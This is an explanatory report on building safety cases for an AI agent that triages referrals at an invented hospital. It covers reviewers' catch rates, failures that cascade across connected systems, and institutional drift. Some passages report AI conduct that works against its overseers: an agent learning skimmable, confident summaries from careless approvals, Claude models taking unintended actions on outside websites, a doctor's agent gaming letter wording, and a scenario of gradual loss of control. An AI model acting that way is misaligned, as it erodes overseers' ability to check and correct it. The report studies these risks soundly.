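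Reviewers did much better in a randomised trial of AI for lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists had the tissue images, so they could check the AI's answer directly. The catch rate may have been below 90 percent, because the 12 observations exclude cases that a pathologist would have got wrong even without the AI.

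A trial in real clinics is also mildly reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a computer could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. The computer did hardly better than chance, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. This result doesn't show how often they corrected the chatbot when it was wrong.

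Reviewers in these experiments therefore caught between about a third and nearly all of the machine's errors. But the machine was wrong much more often than the hospital's agent, in as many as half the cases. Nurses who see an error only every five weeks may be less alert than the participants, who also knew that researchers were watching. A hospital without its own measurement should consider both 0.75 and 0.40 plausible.

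### People who oversee agents

An agent can be harder to check than a diagnostic aid because it takes many steps and may produce plans and records faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly authorise an agent's next step stop paying attention to what they approve.

Most of the evidence cited for the larger claim, that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, comes from people who weren't overseeing agents. The evidence for loss of skill comes partly from the Polish colonoscopy study. The evidence for weaker thinking comes from Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with a language model. One source for the tendency to accept wrong suggestions is a 2021 study of AI-assisted decisions by Buçinca and colleagues. These studies make the claim plausible, but applying them to agents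 requires assuming that overseeing agents has similar effects.

The closest match is a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of software developers who work with agents. (Passi is also a co-author of the position paper.) The developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, or assuming code was correct because it passed its tests. A nurse who reads the agent's summary instead of the family doctor's letter would be taking a similar shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues also cite several first-person accounts of how hard it is to stay engaged.

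Going by their own descriptions, none of these studies followed the same overseers for months and counted how many of an agent's errors they caught. The hospital should plan for a falling catch rate, but it can't tell from these studies how fast the rate will fall or whether it will level off.

People need feedback to adapt, and the hospital's nurses get very little. This is a reason to doubt the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues give a weaker reply to that objection, which is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference explains why the job is harder, but it doesn't establish that people won't get better at it.

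Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, careless approvals count as successes, and the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. The hospital can ask the agent's developer whether it trains the agent on nurses' approvals.

### Why the two miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the agent's miss rate by the nurses' underestimates how many urgent cases the hospital misses. The agent misses 4 percent of urgent cases and nurses working alone miss 3 percent, so multiplying gives 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.12 percent, or 0.06 cases a week. The hospital actually misses 0.5 a week, more than eight times as many.

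Multiplying is correct only if a case that the agent misses is no harder than average for a nurse. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula for a person and a machine that judge each case separately:

chance that both miss = (machine's average miss rate × person's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for the person too. It is negative when each tends to do well on cases that are hard for the other, which is what a hospital would want from a second opinion.

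To see the size of the effect, suppose that 40 of the hospital's 50 urgent cases each week are easy, with obvious symptoms in the letter, and 10 are hard. All the figures are invented.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases a week | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Agent's miss rate | 0.5% | 18% | 4% |
| Nurses' miss rate working alone | 0.5% | 13% | 3% |
| Agent's misses a week | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
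| Missed by both, if nurses don't see the agent's answer | 0.001 | 0.234 | 0.235 |
| Nurses' miss rate on the agent's errors, if they do see it | 5% | 27% | 25% |
| Missed by both, if nurses do see it | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

Nurses who don't see the agent's answer catch about 88 percent of its errors, compared with 97 percent of all urgent cases. The rate is lower for the agent's errors because nine-tenths of them are hard cases, which nurses find hard too. Seeing "routine" on the screen before they decide lowers the rate further, to 75 percent.

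The mammography data contain the same pattern. The aid missed 8 of the 45 easier cancers and 11 of the 15 hardest, and unaided readers missed about 10 percent of the easier ones and 69 percent of the hardest. Multiplying the overall averages suggests that aid and reader would both miss about 8 percent of the cancers. Doing the calculation separately for easy and hard cases gives about 14 percent. (Both figures are rough, partly because Povyakalo and colleagues credit the aid with 41 correctly marked cancers in one table and 45 in another.)

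Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured the overlap more directly in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every one, but the researchers hid its suggestions from the doctors in some consultations. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8 percent of the time if they couldn't.

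Without the hidden suggestions, it would have been easy to blame automation bias for the whole 55.8 percent. The difference of 17 points was not statistically significant, so the study can't establish that automation bias contributed at all. The assistant also improved the doctors' overall accuracy by 12.3 points. (One of the authors works for the company that makes it.)

Shared difficulty also means that improving an agent on difficult cases can help more than improving it on easy ones. In an invented example from Strigini and colleagues, cutting the machine's misses on easy cases by 90 percent reduced the share of cancers that the reader missed only from 18.9 to 18.7 percent. The same cut on difficult cases reduced it to 17.1 percent, even though those cases were much rarer.

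Suppose the developer of the hospital's agent eliminates every error on easy cases. The agent's miss rate falls from 4 to 3.6 percent, but the hospital misses only 0.01 fewer cases a week. The catch rate also drops, from 0.75 to 0.73, because the remaining errors are all on hard cases. A small fall in the catch rate after an update may therefore mean that the agent has improved. The hospital needs the agent's error rate for each kind of case to interpret such a fall.

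### Ways to keep the catch rate up

Explanations and training are the easiest remedies to adopt, but the evidence for both is weak. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training, though the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without the training.

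Explanations may even lead reviewers to catch fewer errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. When the physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support the AI, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. The physicians judged the support themselves, so those who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have judged its sources more favourably.

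Their experiment also tested having physicians answer before seeing the AI's answer. Physicians were right 70.8 percent of the time alone and 82.6 percent after seeing the AI's answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who had already written down a correct answer switched to the AI's about 35 percent of the time. If the nurses did the same, their catch rate would be about 0.88 × 0.65 = 0.57, lower than at launch.

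The hospital can avoid this by having a second nurse settle any disagreement between the first nurse and the agent, rather than letting the first nurse revise the decision alone. The second nurse wouldn't know which answer came from the agent. If the second nurse always decided correctly, the catch rate would be 0.88 and the hospital would miss 0.24 urgent cases a week. The extra reading adds work, and nurses may also dislike the process. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people prefer systems that don't make them think first.

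The hospital could save staff time by reviewing only the riskier referrals, such as those with vague symptoms or those where the agent's confidence was low. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 referrals contain 80 percent of the agent's errors, and the lighter workload keeps the catch rate among them at 0.75. The hospital would then miss 2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.8 cases a week. This is worse than the launch figure, but better than checking every referral with a catch rate of 0.40.

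The benefit depends on which 300 the nurses check. If those 300 contain only half of the errors, the hospital misses 1.25 errors a week, slightly more than if tired nurses checked all 1,000. An agent that is confidently wrong will not flag its own mistakes, so nurses also need to check a random sample of the remaining 700 to find out what the selection misses.

The two methods work well together. The table assumes that checking the agent's decision takes one minute and reading a letter from scratch takes three. These times are made up and don't include settling disagreements or checking the random sample.

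| What nurses do | Missed urgent cases a week | Nurses' time a week |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything, with the catch rate at launch | 0.5 | 17 hours |
| Check everything, with the catch rate down to 0.40 | 1.2 | 17 hours |
| Judge everything before seeing the agent's answer | 0.24 | 50 hours |
| Check the riskiest 300 | 0.8 | 5 hours |
| Judge the riskiest 300 before seeing the agent's answer | 0.6 | 15 hours |

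If nurses judge the riskiest 300 before seeing the agent's decisions, the review takes about as long as checking everything and misses nearly as few cases as at launch. It is also less vulnerable to complacency, since nurses can't approve a decision they haven't seen. If the selection works as assumed, this looks like the best use of the nurses' time. A hospital that can spare the 50 hours would miss fewer cases by having nurses judge everything this way, but the agent would then save them little time.

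The hospital has to measure the catch rate to know which row of the table applies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many of them people notice. They cite research on airport baggage screening, where security staff see artificial threats among the real X-ray images. With ten planted errors a week, each nurse would encounter an error about once a week instead of once every five weeks. The more frequent errors might also keep nurses more alert, though the hospital shouldn't count on that without evidence.

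Planting errors costs little, but someone has to write realistic cases and remove them before they affect a real appointment. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, and nurses may learn to spot the planted cases if managers use the scores to judge nurses' performance. The planted errors must be as hard to catch as the agent's real ones. In the two-category example, if all the planted errors were easy, nurses would catch 95 percent of them but miss a quarter of the real ones.

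## Tracing how the agent ties separate workflows together

Besides sorting referrals, the agent at the invented hospital orders tests, writes in patients' records and runs on another company's model. Each of these connects the referral team to people who may never have heard of the agent. A fault, delay or surge can spread along these connections and harm patients whose referrals the agent handled correctly, or who never had a referral.

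Such connections are easy to overlook because institutions tend to introduce agents one task at a time. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that organisations are currently automating parts of their workflows in isolation. In their example, a bank that hands loan approval to an agent can bring security, compliance and functional problems into its other processes.

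### Listing what the agent touches

Tracing starts with a list of everything the agent reads, writes, triggers and shares with others. The STPA control structure contains some of this, but it shows who directs whom, so two departments that share a supplier may have no arrow between them. The hospital entries are all made up.

| | What it includes | Who else depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Referral letters; patients' records | Family doctors; every ward that writes in the records |
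| Writes | A priority for each referral; a short summary in the record | Outpatient clinics; ward doctors who read the record later |
| Triggers | Blood tests; scans | The laboratory, the scan service, and every ward that waits for their results |
| Shares | A supplier's language model; the hospital network; the nurses' time | The dictation software and the appointment phone line, which use the same model |

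The analyst then checks each entry for four routes of spread:

- **Speed.** How many actions could the agent take before a person could stop it?
- **Surges.** What would happen downstream if the agent sent twice as much work?
- **Common-mode failure.** If this part failed, what else would stop, or go wrong in the same way?
- **Returning data.** Could the agent's output come back later as its own input or training data?

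Design documents may omit some of what the agent does, so the list should also draw on trial records. Huo and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its reasoning steps, tool uses and the responses it got. A week of trajectories might show, for example, that the agent also looks up free beds in a system nobody had listed.

An agent's trajectory ends where a request leaves the agent. To follow a scan request further, an analyst has to visit the scan service and ask what happens to the request there and who is waiting for the results. The analyst can stop when a delay at the next step could no longer make a claim in the safety case false.

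### Connections that nobody designed

Hospitals discovered many hidden connections when they replaced handwritten orders for drugs and tests with computerised ones. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) studied one such system at an American teaching hospital through interviews, observation and a survey of 261 junior doctors. It identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely. For example, some doctors took the amounts on the screen as a guide to the usual dose, when those amounts only reflected what the pharmacy stocked. Cancelling a drug and ordering its replacement were separate steps, so a patient could end up on both.

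The researchers asked how often staff ran into these problems, but did not measure how many patients were harmed or how many errors the system prevented. Still, the dosing example is a clear case of coupling. Information that pharmacists needed to manage stock had become an input to prescribing, although nobody had decided that it should. The referral agent could have a similar effect. Its "routine" label is only meant to rank referrals, but a ward doctor who finds it in the record may read it as a medical opinion that the patient isn't seriously ill.

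*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reported a much more alarming result among 1,942 children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital for specialised care. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced computerised ordering, 2.8 percent of them died, compared with 6.6 percent in the five months afterwards. After adjustment for other differences between the children, the odds of death were about three times as high with computerised ordering.

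Han and colleagues' explanations mostly concern the work around the software. Staff used to order drugs while a child was still on the way to the hospital, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Doctors and nurses also spent more time at computers and less at the bedside, and the hospital had moved its drugs to a central pharmacy at about the same time.

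In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (2006), Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues found no such increase in deaths at a children's hospital in Seattle. The death rate in its intensive care unit was 4.2 percent in the 13 months before computerised ordering and 3.5 percent in the 13 months after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The hospital had prepared standard sets of orders for intensive care in advance.

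Both studies compared a single hospital with its own past, so other changes may have affected the results, and the Pittsburgh study had only five months of data. The patients also differed, since the Seattle figures cover everyone in intensive care. The outcome probably depends on how a hospital fits the system into its work, in which case a good result at one hospital is weak evidence for another. The studies don't show that computerised ordering kills children, or that Seattle's result cancels out Pittsburgh's.

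Before launch, the hospital should therefore ask its nurses what they currently do that isn't in any written procedure. For example, a nurse worried by a letter might phone the scan service to ask for an early slot. Once the agent sends the request, nobody makes that call, and the scan service no longer learns that anyone was worried.

### Errors faster than anyone can stop them

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute fault. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

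In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and that function was still present on the eighth server. It no longer worked properly, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and told the function when to stop. On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million, according to the SEC's press release (2013). (The formal order counts 4 million completed trades.)

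Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the fault, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The main monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

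In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, much of the harm came from programs that were working as designed. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the official report. An investment company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts, 75,000 in all, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that many contracts, done partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

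High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This pushed up the trading volume, and the program responded to rising volume by selling faster, even though few people wanted to buy.

The exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised and started to recover. But many firms' systems had also paused so staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible, but together they left some individual shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000.

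### Whether the safeguards worked

Within weeks, US exchanges began to pause trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10 percent in five minutes. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset limits.

Neither safeguard stopped Knight two years later. The rule for brokers was already in force, but Knight's compliance review had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The pauses were poorly suited to the fault because each depended on the price of a single stock, and Knight was trading 154. Only 37 of those moved by more than 10 percent, and not necessarily within the five minutes required to trigger a pause.

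Exchanges later replaced the pauses with price bands, which block trades outside a set range and halt trading if the price stays at the edge. On 24 August 2015, these bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds, according to the SEC research note discussed in Nadig's *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (2015). A halt in one share can make it harder to price a fund that holds it, so the halts may have spread some of the disruption. By contrast, when market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, an industry working group concluded that they had performed as intended.

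The number of wrong actions a fault causes is the agent's rate of action multiplied by the time people take to stop it. If a fault made the hospital's agent request the same scan six times a minute, and staff took 45 minutes to stop it, the agent would send 270 requests to a service that can do 100 scans a week.

Human approval helps only if it depends on the right quantity. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published final guidance on AI in October 2026. The guidance tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A nurse who approves an agent's scan requests one at a time might pass dozens of plausible ones. An automatic block after the tenth request in a day would limit the damage even if nobody was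 watching, and it would rarely interrupt normal work if the agent usually orders 15 scans a week.

Stopping the agent also gives the nurses more work. In the invented example from earlier, they spend 17 hours a week checking 1,000 decisions, but would spend 50 reading every letter from scratch. The trading firms that fell back on manual work in 2010 had the same difficulty and could keep up with only some of their usual shares. The hospital should decide in advance who will do the extra work and which referrals they will read first.

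### Surges of work downstream

An agent can overload other people without making any errors, because it makes requests easier to produce but no faster to answer. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, faced this problem for its 2027 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited authors to five submissions each, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work.

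The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. Submissions therefore roughly doubled despite the new rules, although there might have been even more without them. AI may not account for the whole increase. The video makes each submission take its authors some time again, whereas a cap only limits how many they can send.

The hospital's scan service can do 100 scans a week. Before launch it receives 80 requests a week, and the agent adds 15, so it still has room to spare on paper. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from request to completed scan is:

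average time = 1 / (capacity − requests)

Both quantities are in scans per week, so the formula gives the time in weeks. At 80 requests per week, the time is 1 / (100 − 80) = 0.05 weeks, or about 8 hours. At 95, it is 1 / (100 − 95) = 0.2 weeks, or about 34 hours. A 19 percent rise in requests quadruples the time.

The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that scan lengths vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), and that one scanner runs day and night, taking requests in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody cancels and that the rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. A scanner open for only part of the week would need a different conversion into hours. If all scans took equally long, the times would be about 5 and 18 hours, still a rise of three and a half times. The exact hours therefore mean little for a real service,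 but the steep rise near full capacity does not depend on the details.

The problem in this example is hard to notice for two reasons. First, the agent orders only 15 scans for every 1,000 referrals, which would look harmless in a report on the agent. Second, the queue grows slowly. In this model it takes roughly 1 / (√capacity − √requests)² weeks to settle, which is about one week at 80 requests but nearly 16 weeks at 95. At 95 requests, a two-week pilot would end before most of the delay had built up.

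The hospital could protect urgent patients by scanning them first. Suppose 20 of the weekly requests are urgent, and none of the agent's are.

| Requests a week | Average time in order of arrival | Urgent requests, if they go first | Routine requests, if urgent ones go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, before the agent | 8 hours | 3.4 hours | 10 hours |
| 85, with the agent limited to 5 | 11 hours | 3.5 hours | 14 hours |
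| 95, with the agent unlimited | 34 hours | 3.7 hours | 42 hours |

Giving urgent requests priority almost completely protects them from the surge, but only if the label is right and staff read it as soon as the request arrives. Urgent cases that both the agent and the nurses miss are labeled routine, so they would wait with the routine scans. The surge therefore makes these misses more harmful, and the hospital would underestimate the risk if it assessed the missed cases and the scan queue separately.

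Limiting the agent to five scans a week avoids most of the delay. Nurses could still order more, but with the limit, some patients might get a useful scan later or not at all. The hospital could also pay for 15 more scans a week, which would bring the average back to 8 hours.

### Failures through a shared supplier

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. In England the outage disrupted a record system that most family doctors' practices use, and practices fell back on paper records and handwritten prescriptions.

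A model supplier can cause a common-mode failure in the same way as CrowdStrike, since one update may reach every customer at once. In the invented hospital, the referral agent, the dictation software and the appointment phone line all use one supplier's model. Suppose each is down 1 percent of the time. If they failed independently, all three would be down together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one millionth, of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year. If every outage came from the shared model, they would be down together 1 percent of the time, or nearly 88 hours a year.

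A joint outage is also harder to handle than three separate ones. When only the referral agent fails, managers can borrow nurses from elsewhere. If the phone line fails too, those nurses may already be answering calls, and neighbouring hospitals with the same supplier will have none to lend.

The CrowdStrike fault was obvious because screens went blank. A model update might instead leave every system running but make them all worse at recognising, for example, unusual symptoms in older patients. This matters particularly if the hospital adds a second AI system to check the agent. Suppose each misses 4 percent of urgent cases. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same urgent case 0.08 times a week on average. If they made exactly the same errors, this would happen twice a week, and the second system would catch none of the cases the agent missed. Two systems built on one model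 are likely to share many errors. The hospital can count them by running both systems on the same old referrals.

Financial regulators have worried about shared suppliers for some time, but they have trouble seeing which firms depend on them. The FSB reported in 2025 that reliance on outside suppliers is particularly difficult to monitor because data are limited and AI systems keep changing. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected risks from AI to increase, potentially rapidly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Bruce (2026) reported in April that the committee thought firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system. The UK government can designate critical suppliers to the financial sector, and a minister said in April that the first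 decisions should come during 2026.

A hospital can map its own suppliers without waiting for regulators. It can ask each supplier which model and cloud service its product depends on, and whether updates go to a few customers before the rest. CrowdStrike promised staged updates like this after its outage. The hospital should also check that its fallback doesn't depend on the same supplier. For example, a procedure for sorting referrals by hand is little use if staff can only read it on the network that has failed.

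### Outputs that return as data

A model can get worse because people act on its predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, so doctors treat the patient, who survives. The record now contains a patient with all the warning signs and a good outcome. A new version trained on such records will underestimate how dangerous the signs are.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. They kept each model at a setting where it identified 90 percent of at-risk patients, and measured its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly did not flag. Retraining a model once after doctors had acted on its predictions reduced specificity by 9 to 39 percent.

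Models also worsened each other's predictions. A model predicting death lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity if the researchers built it after a kidney injury model was already in use. When both ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. Two departments could therefore interfere with each other's models through the patients they share, even without directly exchanging software or data.

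These figures come from a simulation and depend on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works. Hospitals rarely know either in advance, so the size of the loss at a real hospital is uncertain. But the mechanism requires only that doctors respond to warnings and that a developer retrains the model on the results.

The invented hospital's agent could be affected even more directly, because its own labels enter the records. At launch, the agent and the nurses together miss 0.5 urgent cases a week, so after a year the records contain 26 urgent referrals marked routine. If the developer uses these labels as correct answers, it will train the next version to repeat the errors that were hardest to catch.

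The same records also understate the agent's error rate, because they include only the errors that nurses correct. At launch, the agent appears to miss 3 percent of urgent cases (1.5 of 49.5 a week), but it actually misses 4 percent. If the nurses' catch rate falls to 0.40, the apparent miss rate drops to 1.6 percent (0.8 of 48.8), even though the agent still misses 4 percent.

To avoid this, the hospital can record whether the agent or a person set each priority, and judge the agent by patients' later diagnoses instead of their labels. These diagnoses take months to arrive and still depend partly on how quickly the patient was seen. The referrals that nurses judge before seeing the agent's answer are also useful, because the agent hasn't influenced those judgements. If the developer retrains the agent on hospital records, the contract should state which records the developer may use.

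### Agents that belong to other organisations

So far the hospital has controlled at least its own side of every connection. That becomes less useful when another organisation's agent is at the other end. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have:

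- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent and can change any of them.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, but none can change the others' agents.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

Imagine that the family doctors who refer patients to the hospital start using agents to write their letters. A practice sets up its agent to get patients seen quickly. From past letters and appointment dates, the agent finds that patients get earlier appointments when the letter mentions weight loss. It begins to mention even slight weight loss, and the hospital's agent marks more of the practice's referrals as urgent. If the number of urgent referrals rises from 50 to 100 a week while the number of seriously ill patients stays the same, those patients will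 compete with 50 more patients for appointments.

Both agents are doing what their owners asked. The hospital can make its agent less sensitive to weight loss, but the agent would miss some patients for whom the symptom matters, and the practice's agent may find another phrase that works. It would be better for the practices and the hospital to agree on what agents may put in a letter, and to label letters that an agent wrote. The hospital can propose such an agreement but can't force the practices to accept it.

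Reid and colleagues mainly argue that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on the setting. As agents cross more organisational boundaries, control moves from the deployer towards shared rules and public infrastructure. Their report is more useful for working out who could act on a problem than for estimating how likely it is. It covers selected failures, focuses on interactions between agents rather than between agents and people, and acknowledges gaps in the evidence.

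An agent may also cross a boundary its deployer didn't intend it to cross. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies.

The hospital can reduce this risk by having the network block the agent from any system not on its list. It can't block letters from family doctors, because the agent has to read them. The safety case should therefore record other organisations' agents as something the hospital relies on but doesn't control, and the hospital should watch for sudden changes in the letters it receives. If the practices won't say whether they use agents, the doubt about the letters remains an open defeater.

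## Forecasting how rules and authority will shift after deployment

The rules for using the agent can change even while its connections to other departments stay as the hospital listed them. A manager might waive a check, or a supplier might change a default setting. Each change may be sensible, but together they can produce institutional drift. The hospital can't forecast which change will come next, but it can forecast which way the rules are likely to be pushed and work out how far they can change before the claims in its safety case no longer hold.

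### Three accounts of drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, overwork and unsafe operation. Managers steer away from bankruptcy by asking for lower costs, and staff steer away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to move the work towards the boundary of safe operation. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them going.

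Extra safeguards don't stop this movement. When a system has several, dropping one has no visible effect to warn anyone. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts others have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987 to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns. The people making them wanted to save time or money in their own part of the work and couldn't see the whole operation. He didn't blame rule-breaking as such, because staff almost never follow instructions to the letter, and when civil servants do, it is a form of strike.

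The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and later worked for the board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that both accidents had a long history. On earlier flights, rubber O-ring seals had eroded and pieces of foam had broken off. Engineers judged the damage acceptable, and after the shuttle came home, that judgement became part of the basis for their next judgement. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

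The warnings looked much clearer afterwards than they had at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage followed a bad one. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others were so frequent that engineers took them as a sign the shuttle was working as expected. Nobody hid the problems, but senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so in the formal review before each launch they confirmed what the engineers had already concluded. Following the rules also convinced staff that they had done everything possible for safety.

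Snook's *Friendly Fire* examines a case in which people did depart from the rules. In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots changed their radio frequency and identification code when they entered the no-fly zone, but the helicopter crews had got used to keeping the ones they used outside it. After almost two years, investigators had found no single culprit. Snook attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", in which practice slowly moves away from written procedure. According to the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, this happens because rules are general and static while tasks are local and keep changing. Staff find that they can't do the job if they follow every rule, so they develop workarounds.

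Each account leads to a different forecast for the invented hospital:

| Account | What the hospital should expect | What its records would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Managers reduce checking to save money while nurses find quicker ways to check | Costs fall, and known errors don't rise |
| Vaughan | Each renewal of the safety case accepts a little less checking, because the last reduction did no visible harm | Every form is complete and someone has approved every change |
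| Snook | Each clinic develops its own way of using the agent | The manual requires nurses to check everything, but the logs show that they don't |

The hospital needs different checks for different kinds of drift. An auditor who compares practice with the manual would find the clinics' workarounds, but would miss any reductions that managers had formally approved, because the manual would have changed too. To find those, someone has to compare the current manual with the one from launch.

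All three accounts explain past accidents, and none includes a rate. They can therefore help the hospital decide where to look, but they can't be used to estimate how many years it has before problems arise.

### How an agent gains authority

An agent usually gains authority by doing well. As it builds a good record, people check it less and managers let it do more, and eventually few people understand the work well enough to object.

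A clean record from a small clinic is weak evidence, as in the earlier example of the waived check, and it gets weaker as checking gets worse. Suppose nurses find no missed cases among the roughly 65 urgent referrals such a clinic gets in six months. If they catch three-quarters of the agent's errors, its miss rate could still be as high as 6 percent (with 95 percent confidence). If they catch only 40 percent, the manager sees the same clean record, but the miss rate could be as high as 11 percent.

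Less checking then makes wider permissions seem natural. If nurses approve nearly all of the agent's routine test orders, a manager may reasonably ask why the orders need approval at all, and then why the agent shouldn't book follow-up appointments too. But the agent has no record of booking appointments, so the manager is relying on its record with test orders.

The last step is the hardest to reverse, because a manager can restore a check in a day only if enough nurses can still do it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University was concerned that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University added that when people rely too much on AI and talk less to each other, both oversight and the passing on of expertise can break down.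 Both were giving expert opinions rather than reporting measurements.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case, describes a similar sequence. The reviewers looked for ways in which an AI model used inside the company could contribute to severe harm. In one of them, the model has only aims its developers intended. Teams first use it for low-risk jobs such as testing code and writing documentation. It does them well, so they give it more autonomy and supervise it less. The model takes over tasks from senior engineers until it writes most of the new software.

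The reviewers call the result a functional loss of control. Staff no longer understand the code well enough to recognise a fault or step in, and the company's safety systems no longer fit what it is running. The only capability this requires of the model is acting on its own, which is also why an agent is worth buying.

The reviewers consider this highly plausible where oversight isn't robust. They base this judgement on how organisations in other industries have behaved, and had no data on how DeepMind's teams work. Neither their examples of events that should prompt a new assessment nor RobotCorp's triggers include a slow reduction in checking.

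### Approval habits among users of a coding agent

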